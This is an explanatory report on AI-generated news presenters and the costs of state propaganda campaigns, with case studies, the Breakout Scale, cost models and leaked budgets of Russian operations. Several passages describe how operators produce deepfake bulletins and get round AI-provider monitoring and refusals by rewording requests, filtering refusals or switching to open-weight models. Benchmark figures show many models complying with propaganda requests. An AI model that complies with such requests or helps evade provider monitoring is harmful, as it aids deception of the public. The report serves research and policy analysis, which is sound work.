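# Synthetic news presenters and the economics of state propaganda at scale

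## What synthetic presenters are and how a propaganda campaign works

A synthetic presenter is a computer-generated face and voice that reads a script as a newsreader would. Some state broadcasters use such presenters openly, and covert campaigns use them to pass propaganda off as journalism. For example, a clip that spread on Telegram and X in February 2024 appeared to show Julien Fanciulli, a presenter at the French channel France 24, reporting that President Emmanuel Macron had postponed a trip to Ukraine for fear of assassination. According to AAP's *Deepfake TV report fabricates assassination plot*, someone had taken a real bulletin from 12 February, imitated the presenter's voice with AI and changed the on-screen text. France 24 traced the first posting to Pravda.fr, a pro-Russian outlet. Russia's former president Dmitry Medvedev wrote about the report as if it were real.

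A forger with an editing suite and a good mimic could have made something similar decades ago. The question is whether generative AI (software that produces text, sound and images on request) changes what propaganda costs, how many people it reaches and how easily investigators find it. It may instead mainly add volume, with more items reaching roughly the same small audience. In *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika, a US firm that studies social networks, reviewed seven well-documented campaigns and found that AI had made production faster and larger while quality stayed low. This finding leaves the questions of cost, reach and detection open, and the judgement on quality is the part most likely to become outdated.

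### Making the video

The operator first gives a language model a topic, a line to take and a length, and the model writes a news script in a newsreader's style. These scripts often open with a true event and then add the false claim. The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) describes this pattern in a network of 30 TikTok accounts that posted more than 550 videos in nine months. Nearly nine in ten of these videos told viewers something untrue or misleading about Singapore or Malaysia.

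Text-to-speech software then converts the script into speech. The operator can pick a stock voice or clone a real person's voice from recordings, which are easy to find for a television journalist.

The next step is to produce the presenter's face. A stock avatar is a likeness that a company builds from footage of an actor and offers to customers. The London firm Synthesia, whose software almost certainly produced the presenters of the fictitious outlet Wolf News, advertised such avatars, according to Hong Kong Free Press. They can be convincing, and The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reports that Graphika's researchers at first took the Wolf News presenters for paid actors. For a custom avatar, the customer supplies the footage or a generated image, so the result can resemble a real person or nobody. Lip-synchronisation software matches a mouth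 shape to each sound in the audio and redraws the mouth frame by frame. An operator who starts from a genuine bulletin, as in the Fanciulli clip, needs no avatar, because the footage already contains the studio, the suit and the gestures.

Editing adds the studio background, logo, caption strip and stock footage, much of it using templates. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* documents a YouTube operation of more than 29 accounts that relied on InVideo, a commercial video-making service, to combine AI narration, synthetic thumbnails and stock footage repeatedly in the same layout. To add a language, the operator translates the script and regenerates the voice and lip synchronisation. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found one recurring set of AI personas commenting on world affairs in English, French, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

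A conventional bulletin needs a writer, a newsreader, a camera and sound crew, an editor and a graphics designer, and each extra language needs a translator and usually another newsreader. Software can now do most of that work. The saving is probably greatest for each language after the first, where the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more item) falls to little more than the cost of running the software again. Someone still has to decide what the presenter should say, check the result for mistakes and get it to an audience.

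### Four different uses

News coverage tends to group all of this together, though the deception differs a good deal from case to case. When a state broadcaster uses an avatar openly, as China's news agency Xinhua has done since 2018, the avatar saves studio time and viewers can know whose programme they are watching. Researchers call outlets that a government openly owns or controls "overt state media".

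An invented presenter for a fake outlet hides the source of a video. In December 2025 a "reporter" for Live 24, a French news channel that does not exist, announced that a coup had taken place in France. The video drew millions of views and alarmed at least one African leader, and Meta at first left it up despite an appeal from Macron, as Nordstrom (2025) reported for France 24. A government may not be behind every such video. Sadek and Turner traced over 300 channels, accounts and other assets built around AI personas or deepfakes of public figures. They could not identify the operators, but thought some might be seeking advertising revenue or similar income.

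A cloned presenter imitates a real journalist and so benefits from the trust that journalist has spent years earning. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation distinguishes digital copies of a journalist from generated speech laid over a genuine television report. The centre also said that TikTok had removed more than 90 fake videos and 20 accounts in October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Росія використовує ШІ-копії відомих журналісток для поширення дезінформації* (2026). The basic method of faking a news report needs only a broadcaster's logo and graphics, so larger counts may include reports without a cloned presenter. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, but Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) notes that operators only sometimes cloned a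 reporter's voice.

Automated text involves no presenter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation nicknamed No Bell, in which a user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write long articles about African politics. African news sites ran many of them under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who seems not to exist. Findings about text may not apply to video, so an experiment on whether readers believe an AI-written article is weak evidence about whether viewers trust a synthetic presenter.

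### From plan to effect

A video or an article is one component of an influence operation, an organised effort to sway opinion in a target audience. The operation is covert if it hides who is behind it. Operators plan the campaign, produce the material, set up accounts and websites, and distribute the material to the audience. If they succeed, the campaign affects what the audience thinks or does.

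OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators planned to build a think tank with its own "sovereignty index", which made Russia look good and Western countries look bad. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the articles, make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise in Russian what those channels were doing. Besides the website, they had accounts on five platforms, some in the institute's name and others that looked like ordinary users. They posted links and replied to real Substack users, asking them to follow the institute. Typical posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000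 to 20,000 followers each. It is unknown whether any reader came to think better of Russia.

In this case and most others, AI affects production most directly, but it also helps with other parts of a campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across platforms and had it polish their work reports. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

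The later links are harder to automate. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, sets out four conditions for a propagandist to use a language model successfully: a suitable model exists, the propagandist can reliably get access to it, the output is disseminated, and somebody's beliefs change. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the maker's sight, have largely met the first two conditions, but the last two remain difficult. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, told Canadian parliamentarians about Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted hundreds of items on hundreds of platforms between 2014 and 2019. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, its reach, meaning the number of real people who saw an item, was apparently zero.

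In an operation that OpenAI nicknamed Fish Food, linked to the Russian network Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. Since the tweets had roughly the same content, the comparison suggests that distribution explains most of the gap in views. But AI wrote all of them, so it doesn't show how a human propagandist's tweets would have fared on the same accounts.

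### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often rate operations on the six-step scale in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sorts them by whether they move between platforms, between communities, and out into the press and politics. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI put a cluster called "Tech and Tariffs", which showed no sign of breaking out, in this category. Category Two covers one community on several platforms, or several communities on one. The Takaichi campaign seems to fit here. Its memes appeared on X, Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube, and as of late November 2025 none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views. A Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of this category and Fish Food at the top.

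An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its material. No Bell narrowly qualified through its articles on African news sites. So did Trolling Stone, a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, because regional Argentine outlets appear to have published some of its articles. In Category Five, celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify the operation. Medvedev's post about the France 24 clip would literally count, though a Russian politician repeating a pro-Russian fake presumably brings it fewer new viewers than a French politician would. Category Six requires a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence. In May 2016, for instance, the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg, used Facebook pages to draw two opposing groups of Americans to the same Islamic centre in Houston.

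A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. No Bell rates above Fish Food, but No Bell's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, while Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

The categories also don't measure persuasion. Nimmo wanted a tool that researchers could apply as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check. Outsiders can see where a post has travelled, but they rarely know what the operators hoped to achieve. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* says the scale lets analysts assess impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. That approach is reasonable for operations that seek a mass audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for those that don't, such as fake personas that build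 relationships inside a community. The scale also fits harassment poorly. According to the Chinese user's status reports, operators circulated a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, a tactic that could achieve its aim by reaching very few people.

### Actors, behaviour, content and attribution

Investigators also distinguish between who runs a campaign, how it operates and what it publishes, usually in the terms set out in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019). The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign while hiding their role in it. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as bots, fake accounts and paid engagement. Content is the post, article or video itself, the only part that every user can see. Platforms have far better data on actors and behaviour than outsiders do.

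The content of a campaign therefore tends to be discovered first and the actor behind it last. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread reports of a toxic chemical incident in Louisiana, which officials soon recognised as a hoax. It emerged later that the accounts had been working together, and the platforms and the US government took a few more years to name the Internet Research Agency as the operator. A synthetic presenter is part of a campaign's content, so identifying one reveals very little about who made it or whether fake accounts spread it.

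AI could make detection harder or easier. Goldstein and colleagues expected networks to be harder to detect if AI worded every post differently, because copied text often exposes them. But operators who use a commercial chatbot leave a record with its maker, and OpenAI's inquiry into a few AI-written posts led it to the whole Burke Institute. Operators can avoid that exposure by using open-weight models, and the Chinese status reports mention locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

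Attribution means judging who runs a campaign, and with how much confidence. It usually rests on many small clues, such as the language of the prompts, working hours and the locations of page administrators. An article on the Burke Institute's website, for example, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, which does not by itself implicate the Russian government. Many cases are not attributed at all. The European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia scales up disinformation operations with AI, new report shows*. The service linked 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed.

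### What each kind of evidence can show

Cost models estimate how much AI could save per item, given assumptions about how much of its output is usable, and budgets record what operators spend or ask for. Neither shows who watched. Case reports and takedown reports (the accounts that platforms and AI companies publish of networks they have removed) are the best source on methods, but they cover only operators who got caught, and an AI company mainly sees what passes through its own models. In OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for example, the operators made videos with other firms' tools. Audience counts indicate reach, but operators can fake both views and followers. Experiments can isolate the effect of an article or a face on people's opinions, though usually among people who have agreed to look at it, while surveys record what viewers say about artificial presenters. Detection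 tests measure how well people or software recognise fakes under set conditions. Chatbot audits check whether propaganda turns up in answers, but they don't show how many users asked. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) proposes the demanding standard that a campaign has an effect only if behaviour changes compared with what would probably have happened without it.

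## What cost models predict about cheap content

AI saves propagandists money mainly on wages. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates this saving for short social media posts. Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), based the estimate on journalists' reports of pay and quotas at Russian troll farms. The calculation is easy to redo with new figures, which is useful because some of his are out of date.

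### The cost of one post

An operator who pays each writer w dollars an hour for L posts an hour pays w/L dollars per post. The evidence for both numbers is thin. Job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka got a job offer from Cyber Front Z, apparently a related organization, at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, whereas the agency's Twitter staff had to write only five or six posts an hour.

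Musser used Monte Carlo estimation, sampling random combinations of w between $1.41 and $9.53 and L between 5 and 25. The average cost was $0.44 a post, with extremes of $0.06 and $1.91. Cyber Front Z's pay and quota imply 6 to 14 cents a comment, while the agency's advertised pay and Twitter quota imply at least 46 cents a tweet, so the average fits neither operation alone, though it may fit a mixture of the two.

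In the AI version, a language model drafts the posts and a person reviews them, perhaps with some light editing. Reviewing is faster than writing by a factor a, so each draft takes up w/(aL) in wages. Running the model adds a computing cost, IC. Only a share p of the drafts (the usable rate) is fit to publish, so the operator needs 1/p drafts for every post. This gives:

cost per published post = (w/(aL) + IC) / p

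Suppose a person's wages come to 44 cents for each post they write, and reviewing a model's draft takes them a sixth as long as writing a post. If generating a draft costs 1 cent, each reviewed draft costs $0.44/6 + $0.01, or about 8.3 cents. If 75% of drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 11 cents. The operator therefore saves about 33 cents per post compared with human writing, or about $3.3 million on ten million posts.

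Musser's averages are slightly less favourable because he let a vary from 2 to 10, and slow reviewers raise the average cost more than fast ones lower it. At p = 0.75, he expected a saving of a little over two-thirds, or about $3 million on ten million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. For a highly reliable model, he put the saving at up to 70%.

AI drafts cost more than human writing when the usable rate, p, is below 1/a + IC × L/w. This break-even rate is 0.19 in the example and averages about 0.25 across Musser's samples, so an operator could typically throw away three drafts in four and spend no more than it would on human writers. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from a. If reviewing is only twice as fast as writing, at least half the drafts have to be usable. Musser took his range for a from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. In one study,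 programmers at Google accepted 25% of suggestions and became 6% more efficient overall, which implies a = 4.26. It is unclear whether checking a tweet resembles checking code.

Some states have published more than ten million posts. Using data that Twitter released on networks it had removed, Musser estimated about 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, and 15 million for Turkey. Russia had about 5 million and China 3.9 million. At the Russian or Chinese volume, the saving would be between $1 million and $2 million over several years, which would matter more to a private contractor than to a government. Some networks would have saved nothing, since many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were verses of the Quran that simple programs already published.

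### Cheaper computing and the human reviewer

The estimate of computing cost is the most out of date. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4's output (a token is a word or part of one), so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed for up to ten times as much, in case operators ran models on their own hardware. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, under pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By November it was listing a newer small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50 per million tokens of output and $0.10 per million of input. With a 500-token prompt, a 40-token post costs $0.00007 from that model and $0.007 from the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Both figures would be higher if the model reasoned at length first.

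Using Luna's price in the worked example lowers the cost of a post from 11.1 cents to 9.8 cents. The reviewer's wages already made up nearly nine-tenths of the total, so an operator who has every draft checked gains little from the price war between AI companies.

An operator who skips review saves a great deal. Ten million unreviewed drafts from GPT-6 Luna would cost about $700, compared with $4.4 million for human writers. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that fully automated production is already possible, even with small models that an operator can run privately. The study found that such models kept up an assigned persona with remarkable consistency, but it adds that this consistency might help investigators spot them.

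The drawback of full automation is that nobody catches the mistakes. In April 2023, for example, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because no one had read the output. Musser thought full automation could still suit campaigns of distraction, where the quality of any single post hardly matters. He expected people to stay involved in campaigns that need believable personas or a consistent argument.

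Cheap computing has made careless campaigns almost free, and careful ones only a little cheaper than they were in 2023. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, model a whole information market with this asymmetry. They assume that AI replaces labour in low-quality production (an elasticity of substitution above one) but complements it in high-quality production (an elasticity below one). In their model, producers shift towards low-quality content, and the market settles at an inefficient level of what the paper calls pollution. However, the model assumes that producers maximise profit, which fits a YouTube channel funded by advertising better than a ministry trying to spread a message.

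### Monitoring as a cost

People who use a commercial model through its maker's servers can lose their access if the maker notices what they are doing. Musser treats this as one more expense. Let λ be the chance that any one draft leads to detection, and P the cost of getting round the resulting ban. Each draft then costs an extra λP on average:

cost per published post = (w/(aL) + IC + λP) / p

He assumed that opening a new account and getting back to work takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, for an average penalty of $6.84. In the worked example, a detection rate of 1% raises the cost of a post from 11 cents to 20 cents. The saving disappears when the detection rate, λ, reaches about 3.6%, or one ban for every 28 drafts ((0.75 × $0.44 − $0.083)/$6.84).

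Musser's average for this threshold is 4%, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 12%. In a plain-language summary for CSET, he used 10%, which would remove the saving under almost any of his assumptions, but he acknowledged that this rate would be extremely hard to achieve. Below about 0.1%, monitoring hardly changes the operator's costs.

These thresholds depend heavily on the penalty, and $6.84 may well be too low. If the provider's identity checks raised the cost of getting around a ban to $100, a detection rate of 0.25% would cancel the saving in the example. Detection can also expose a whole campaign, as it did with the Burke Institute, and Musser's formula has no term for that loss.

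There is a more basic limit on what monitoring can do, because the operator doesn't have to go back to human writers. Suppose that an open-weight model is available with a usable rate of 0.70, slightly worse than the commercial model's 0.75. Nobody monitors it, so a post costs $0.083/0.70, or 11.9 cents. The commercial model costs 11.1 cents before any bans. Monitoring can add at most 0.8 cents to the cost of a post before the operator does better by switching, and it adds that much once the detection rate reaches 0.09%, or one ban in about 1,150 drafts. More generally, with p₁ for the commercial model and p₂ for the open-weight one, an operator who minimises cost stays with the commercial model only while

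λP < (w/(aL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The closer the two usable rates are, the less monitoring can cost the operator. The following table sets out the example.

| How the operator produces the post | Cost per post | Cost of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Commercial model (p = 0.75), no bans | $0.11 | $1.1 million |
| Commercial model, 1% detection rate | $0.20 | $2.0 million |
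| Commercial model, 3.6% detection rate | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Open-weight model (p = 0.70) | $0.12 | $1.2 million |

On ten million posts, perfect monitoring would cost this operator about $79,000, compared with $3.3 million if human writers were the only alternative. Musser gives $740,000 for the same pair of usable rates, with a range up to $3.0 million. That looks like a mistake, since his formula yields no more than about $930,000 at the extremes of his inputs. The same paper's estimate of under $250,000, for an open-weight model that performs 90% as well as the commercial one, does agree with the formula.

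Downloading and adapting an open-weight model costs little upfront. Musser assumed $600, based on a Stanford project, and found that an adapted model became cheaper than an equally good commercial one after roughly 130,000 outputs if the commercial provider caught one draft in a thousand. Training a model from scratch, at the $4.6 million estimated for GPT-3, would pay for itself only after about 410 million outputs. One well-known study estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials seem to write them, and none would gain by paying for a model.

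### Which models will do the work

Developers can also raise an operator's costs by training models to refuse requests for propaganda, which lowers p. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested how often current models comply with such requests in *InfoOps Bench*. They collected potentially harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, left out those a fact-check had rated true, and asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting the rest. Their four prompts ranged from a bare request to a cover story about a news influencer. A second model judged the answers, counting each as compliant if it repeated the claim intact or made it worse.

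Compliance ranged from 9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Only Anthropic's three models fell below Musser's average break-even rate of 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models complied 45% to 54% of the time. Among models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied 67% of the time and Google's Gemma 4 31B 78%.

Compliance is only a rough stand-in for the usable rate, p. The benchmark measures whether a model passed the claim on, but a post can pass the claim on and still be too clumsy to use. The Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60% of their answers by inventing details, which some operators would welcome and others would have to cut. If compliance did equal the usable rate, p₂ would be above p₁ and the open-weight model would be cheaper from the start. Monitoring would then be irrelevant for many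 operators, because they would choose that model even without bans.

Refusals also cost less than Musser's formula implies. The formula counts the full review time for every rejected draft, but a reviewer can discard a refusal at a glance, and simple software could probably filter out most of them. Operators can also reword a refused request. A refusal might, however, prompt the provider to look at the account. Overall, the figures suggest that refusals are a nuisance for operators who insist on particular commercial models and not much of an obstacle for the rest.

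Operators do not always choose the cheapest option. Musser noted that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed, and he suspected that ease of use mattered more than capability. Saving money may even hurt some propaganda departments, if their standing depends on how many people they employ. OpenAI was still catching influence operations on ChatGPT in 2026, which suggests that not all operators follow Musser's formula. Perhaps they thought detection was unlikely, or found ChatGPT more convenient than running their own model.

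### The cost of a minute of presenter video

Musser's estimates cover only text, but the same calculation works for video if the unit is one finished minute and IC is the fee for an avatar service. According to Synthesia's *Pricing that scales with your needs*, a typical finished minute uses about 100 credits. That comes to about $1.50 on the monthly Starter and Pro plans and $1.00 to $1.10 on the annual ones. HeyGen, a rival service, charged $0.60 to $7.20 a minute in November 2026, depending on the avatar's type and software. Custom presenters cost extra. Synthesia charges $1,000 a year for a studio avatar, and HeyGen charges $2.13 to create a "digital twin".

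British hire rates give some idea of what conventional news production costs. Teesside University's *Athena broadcast news studio* is available for £550 a day, with three cameras, autocue and technical support. Freelance rates from the broadcasting union Bectu, presumably for a day's shift, add £270 for a news picture editor and £210 for an assistant floor manager. The total is £1,030, or roughly $1,340 at $1.30 to the pound, excluding a writer and a newsreader. The University of Bath's *Creative services price list* gives a similar total, with £510 for a day's filming and £440 for a day's editing. If a team finishes 30 minutes of news in a day, the Teesside arrangement costs about $45 a minute.

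Suppose a worker earning $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's wage range, spends 15 minutes on each draft minute of avatar video, the service charges $1.50 per draft minute, and three in four drafts are usable. Each usable minute then costs ($1.37 + $1.50)/0.75, or about $3.80. With HeyGen's most expensive avatar, it costs about $11.40. The 15 minutes and the usable rate are guesses, and nobody seems to have published better figures for propaganda video.

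This comparison exaggerates the saving because it compares Russian wages with British studio rates. If the worker earned a British picture editor's wage of roughly $44 an hour, the first figure would rise to about $17 a minute. A state broadcaster also already owns a studio and employs newsreaders, so an extra minute of conventional news costs it much less than $45. The saving is probably largest for an operator with no studio, such as a contractor inventing a foreign news channel.

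For video, unlike text, the fee is a large part of the cost, more than half of the $3.80. Falling prices therefore still matter to people who make presenter videos, and so does a low usable rate, because they pay for every discarded draft. Operators can reduce this waste by checking the script before they generate the video. Synthesia also moderates every video its customers make.

The difference is largest for translation. HeyGen charges $0.81 to $1.50 a minute to translate a video and match the speaker's lips to the new language. Putting a ten-minute bulletin into nine more languages would cost between $73 and $135, plus the cost of checking the translations. At the studio rate above, the same 90 minutes would cost about $4,000, and the operator would need nine more newsreaders.

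### Two predictions about what cheap content leads to

These sums exclude the cost of attracting an audience and of the fake accounts and distribution channels that a campaign needs. Musser thought the accounts and channels might cost more than the content. Researchers who agree that content has become cheap can still disagree about the consequences.

Goldstein and colleagues set out the more worrying forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). Musser co-wrote the paper, so his cost model quantifies part of that forecast and is not independent support for it. They argued that a lack of resources, poor content and the risk of discovery hold back existing campaigns, and that language models could ease all three. As costs fell, more groups would find propaganda worth trying, and firms that sell it as a service would gain an advantage by automating. Campaigns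 would grow, and operators could afford to test messages on one platform before using them on others, or to hold individual conversations through chatbots. The writing would improve most for propagandists who knew little of their targets' language and culture.

Their examples show that one person can produce and post such content with few resources. In 2019 a medical student at Harvard submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Another researcher trained a model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. Both cases are good evidence that production had become easy, but neither shows that any reader changed their mind. The authors described their forecasts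 as possibilities, not inevitabilities.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to this kind of forecast in *Misinformation reloaded* by looking at the audience. They argued that extra supply increases consumption only if people want more misinformation than they can find, or if misinformation is scarce, and they saw no evidence for either. False stories are plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. Those users tend to be partisan or to distrust institutions, and they already had no trouble finding such material. Attention is also limited, so only so many items can go viral, however many people publish. On this view, the main expense is reaching people, and generative AI does little to reduce it.

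They doubted that better content would change much either. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help journalists, and because people read far more reliable news than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, later made the same case about voting, again calling the concerns overblown.

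Past influence operations partly support this reply. More content would have helped Secondary Infektion little, and follower counts probably explain most of the gap in views between Fish Food's tweets.

Still, the reply applies better to the public as a whole than to a single operator. Even if total attention is fixed, one operator can gain it at the expense of others, and publishing a thousand videos instead of ten gives more chances of a hit. A campaign aimed at a close election or a small diaspora can also matter without shifting the overall mix of news a country consumes. The argument also concerns misinformation, whereas much state propaganda consists of true stories chosen to suit a government.

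Simon and his co-authors conceded that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with plenty of competing media, and that they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Their argument depends on supply already being ample. That is clearly true of English-language political content, but it may not be true of video news in languages with few broadcasters, where a translation fee of about a dollar a minute changes costs the most. Those languages are the first places to look for any new audiences that cheap content reaches.

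The two forecasts are also compatible up to a point. An operator who saves $3 million on writers can spend it on advertising or established accounts. Its audience would then grow because of AI, even though distribution remained the bottleneck. So a larger audience after an operator adopts AI refutes the sceptics only if the operator's spending on distribution stayed the same.

A fair test would follow the same accounts before and after they adopt AI. Suppose a network used to publish 100 videos a month with 1,000 genuine views each, and now uses AI to publish 1,000 videos a month. If supply was limiting its audience, views per video should stay fairly close to 1,000 and the monthly total should rise towards a million. If demand was the limit, the total should stay near 100,000 and the average should fall towards 100. Most real cases will probably fall between these two outcomes, and fake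 views could easily obscure the result.

Goldstein and colleagues' forecast of new actors would gain support if investigators kept finding groups that could not have afforded a campaign before, especially groups working in languages that earlier operators ignored. A rise in the number of known campaigns would be weaker evidence, because AI companies have also begun to look for them. Simon, Altay and Mercier's forecast would gain support if viewers of new AI channels already watched similar material, or if spending on writers fell but genuine audiences did not grow to match, even among operators who put the savings into promotion.

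## What the rest of a campaign costs: budgets, staff and fake accounts

Cheaper content saves an operator money only in proportion to content's share of the budget. Suppose content takes up 20% of a campaign's budget and AI cuts its cost by 75%, as in the worked example based on Musser's model. The whole campaign then costs 15% less (0.20 × 0.75), and even free content would save only 20%.

The operator could instead keep the same budget, divide it the same way, and publish four times as many items. Each item would then have a quarter as much advertising, account support and staff time behind it, so the campaign's reach might hardly grow.

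The 20% is an assumption, because operators don't publish what they spend. The few known figures come from a criminal case, leaks and national budgets. Sellers of fake accounts advertise their prices, which provides some of the missing data.

### The Internet Research Agency

The most detailed record of campaign costs is FBI agent David Holt's affidavit, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Elena Khusyaynova. She was the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, the wider Russian operation that included the Internet Research Agency. She sent itemised budgets about once a month to Concord, the group of companies that funded the project and belonged to the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin.

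The project spent about 720 million rubles ($12 million) in 2016 and 733 million ($12.2 million) in 2017 to reach audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. For the first half of 2018, Khusyaynova budgeted more than 650 million rubles. About 3.7 million of this was for Facebook advertisements, 385,000 for Instagram advertisements, and 1.1 million for bloggers and "developing accounts" on Twitter. Together these were 0.8% of the budget. She also listed domain names, proxy servers, payments to activists, and rented software that managed tweets and generated followers, but Holt gave no figures for these.

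Holt didn't give the wage bill either, but he wrote that the project employed hundreds of people. If there were 400, each working 2,000 hours a year at the $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in the agency's job advertisements, wages would have been roughly $2.3 million to $7.6 million, or 19% to 62% of spending in 2017. The share spent on content staff must be lower, because some of these people worked in IT, finance, analysis and search-engine optimisation.

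Much of the cost of distribution was probably in wages rather than in the tiny advertising budget. According to Holt, fake personas, pages and groups became the operation's main way of reaching large numbers of Americans, and employees had to build up those followings. If the same employee wrote a post, published it and answered the replies, it is hard to divide that employee's wages between content and distribution.

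### A successor that paid for publication

Prigozhin died in August 2023, but his former associates still run part of his organisation, which they call the Company, under the supervision of Russia's foreign intelligence service. An anonymous source sent 76 of its internal documents to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African publication, and a group of news organisations authenticated them. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) reports that the Company's budget was nearly $7.3 million from January to October 2024. It had up to 98 operatives in Saint Petersburg, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

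The Company often spent more than $300,000 of its roughly $750,000 a month on getting articles published. Journalists and outlets received up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. Some of this money paid for writing. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, wrote articles for $50 each, and three of them earned him more than his usual monthly salary. At $10,000, though, the Company was clearly paying for access to an outlet's readers.

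Placement therefore took at least 40% of the budget in a typical month, leaving at most about 60% for content. Cutting the cost of content by 75% would have saved the Company at most about 45% of its budget. The saving would probably have been much smaller, because the same 60% also had to cover travelling consultants, offices and a contribution to a radio station. If content took a quarter of that 60%, the saving would have been about 11% of the budget.

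| Budget | Share spent on content | Fall in total cost if content becomes 75% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed campaign | 20% | 15% |
| Project Lakhta in 2017, if all the estimated wages paid for content | 19% to 62% | 14% to 47% |
| The Company in 2024, if everything except placement paid for content | about 60% | about 45% |

The two real cases are upper limits. They do not rule out that AI saves some operators much more than 15%, especially those who mainly employ writers.

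### The Social Design Agency

Two leaks from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm, contain more about output than about money. The SDA was one of the main organisations behind Doppelganger, a campaign that has imitated the websites of real news outlets since 2022. Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) describe the first leak as hacked material that the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* received. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that in these files the SDA claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments and 39,899 other items, including 4,641 videos, in the first four months of 2024. The SDA's staff list included "ideologists", eight "commentators" and one "bot farm operator".

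The claimed total is about 280,000 comments a day, or 35,000 for each commentator. Either software posted nearly all of them or the SDA made the number up, and it had a motive to exaggerate. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 of the leaked documents, concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. The blogger onepercentrule, summarizing the study in *Weapons of mass confusion*, explains that the SDA cited press coverage and fact-checks as proof of success when it wanted more funding.

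The SDA also paid for distribution. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) documents its use of Meta's advertising system to spread Doppelganger material.

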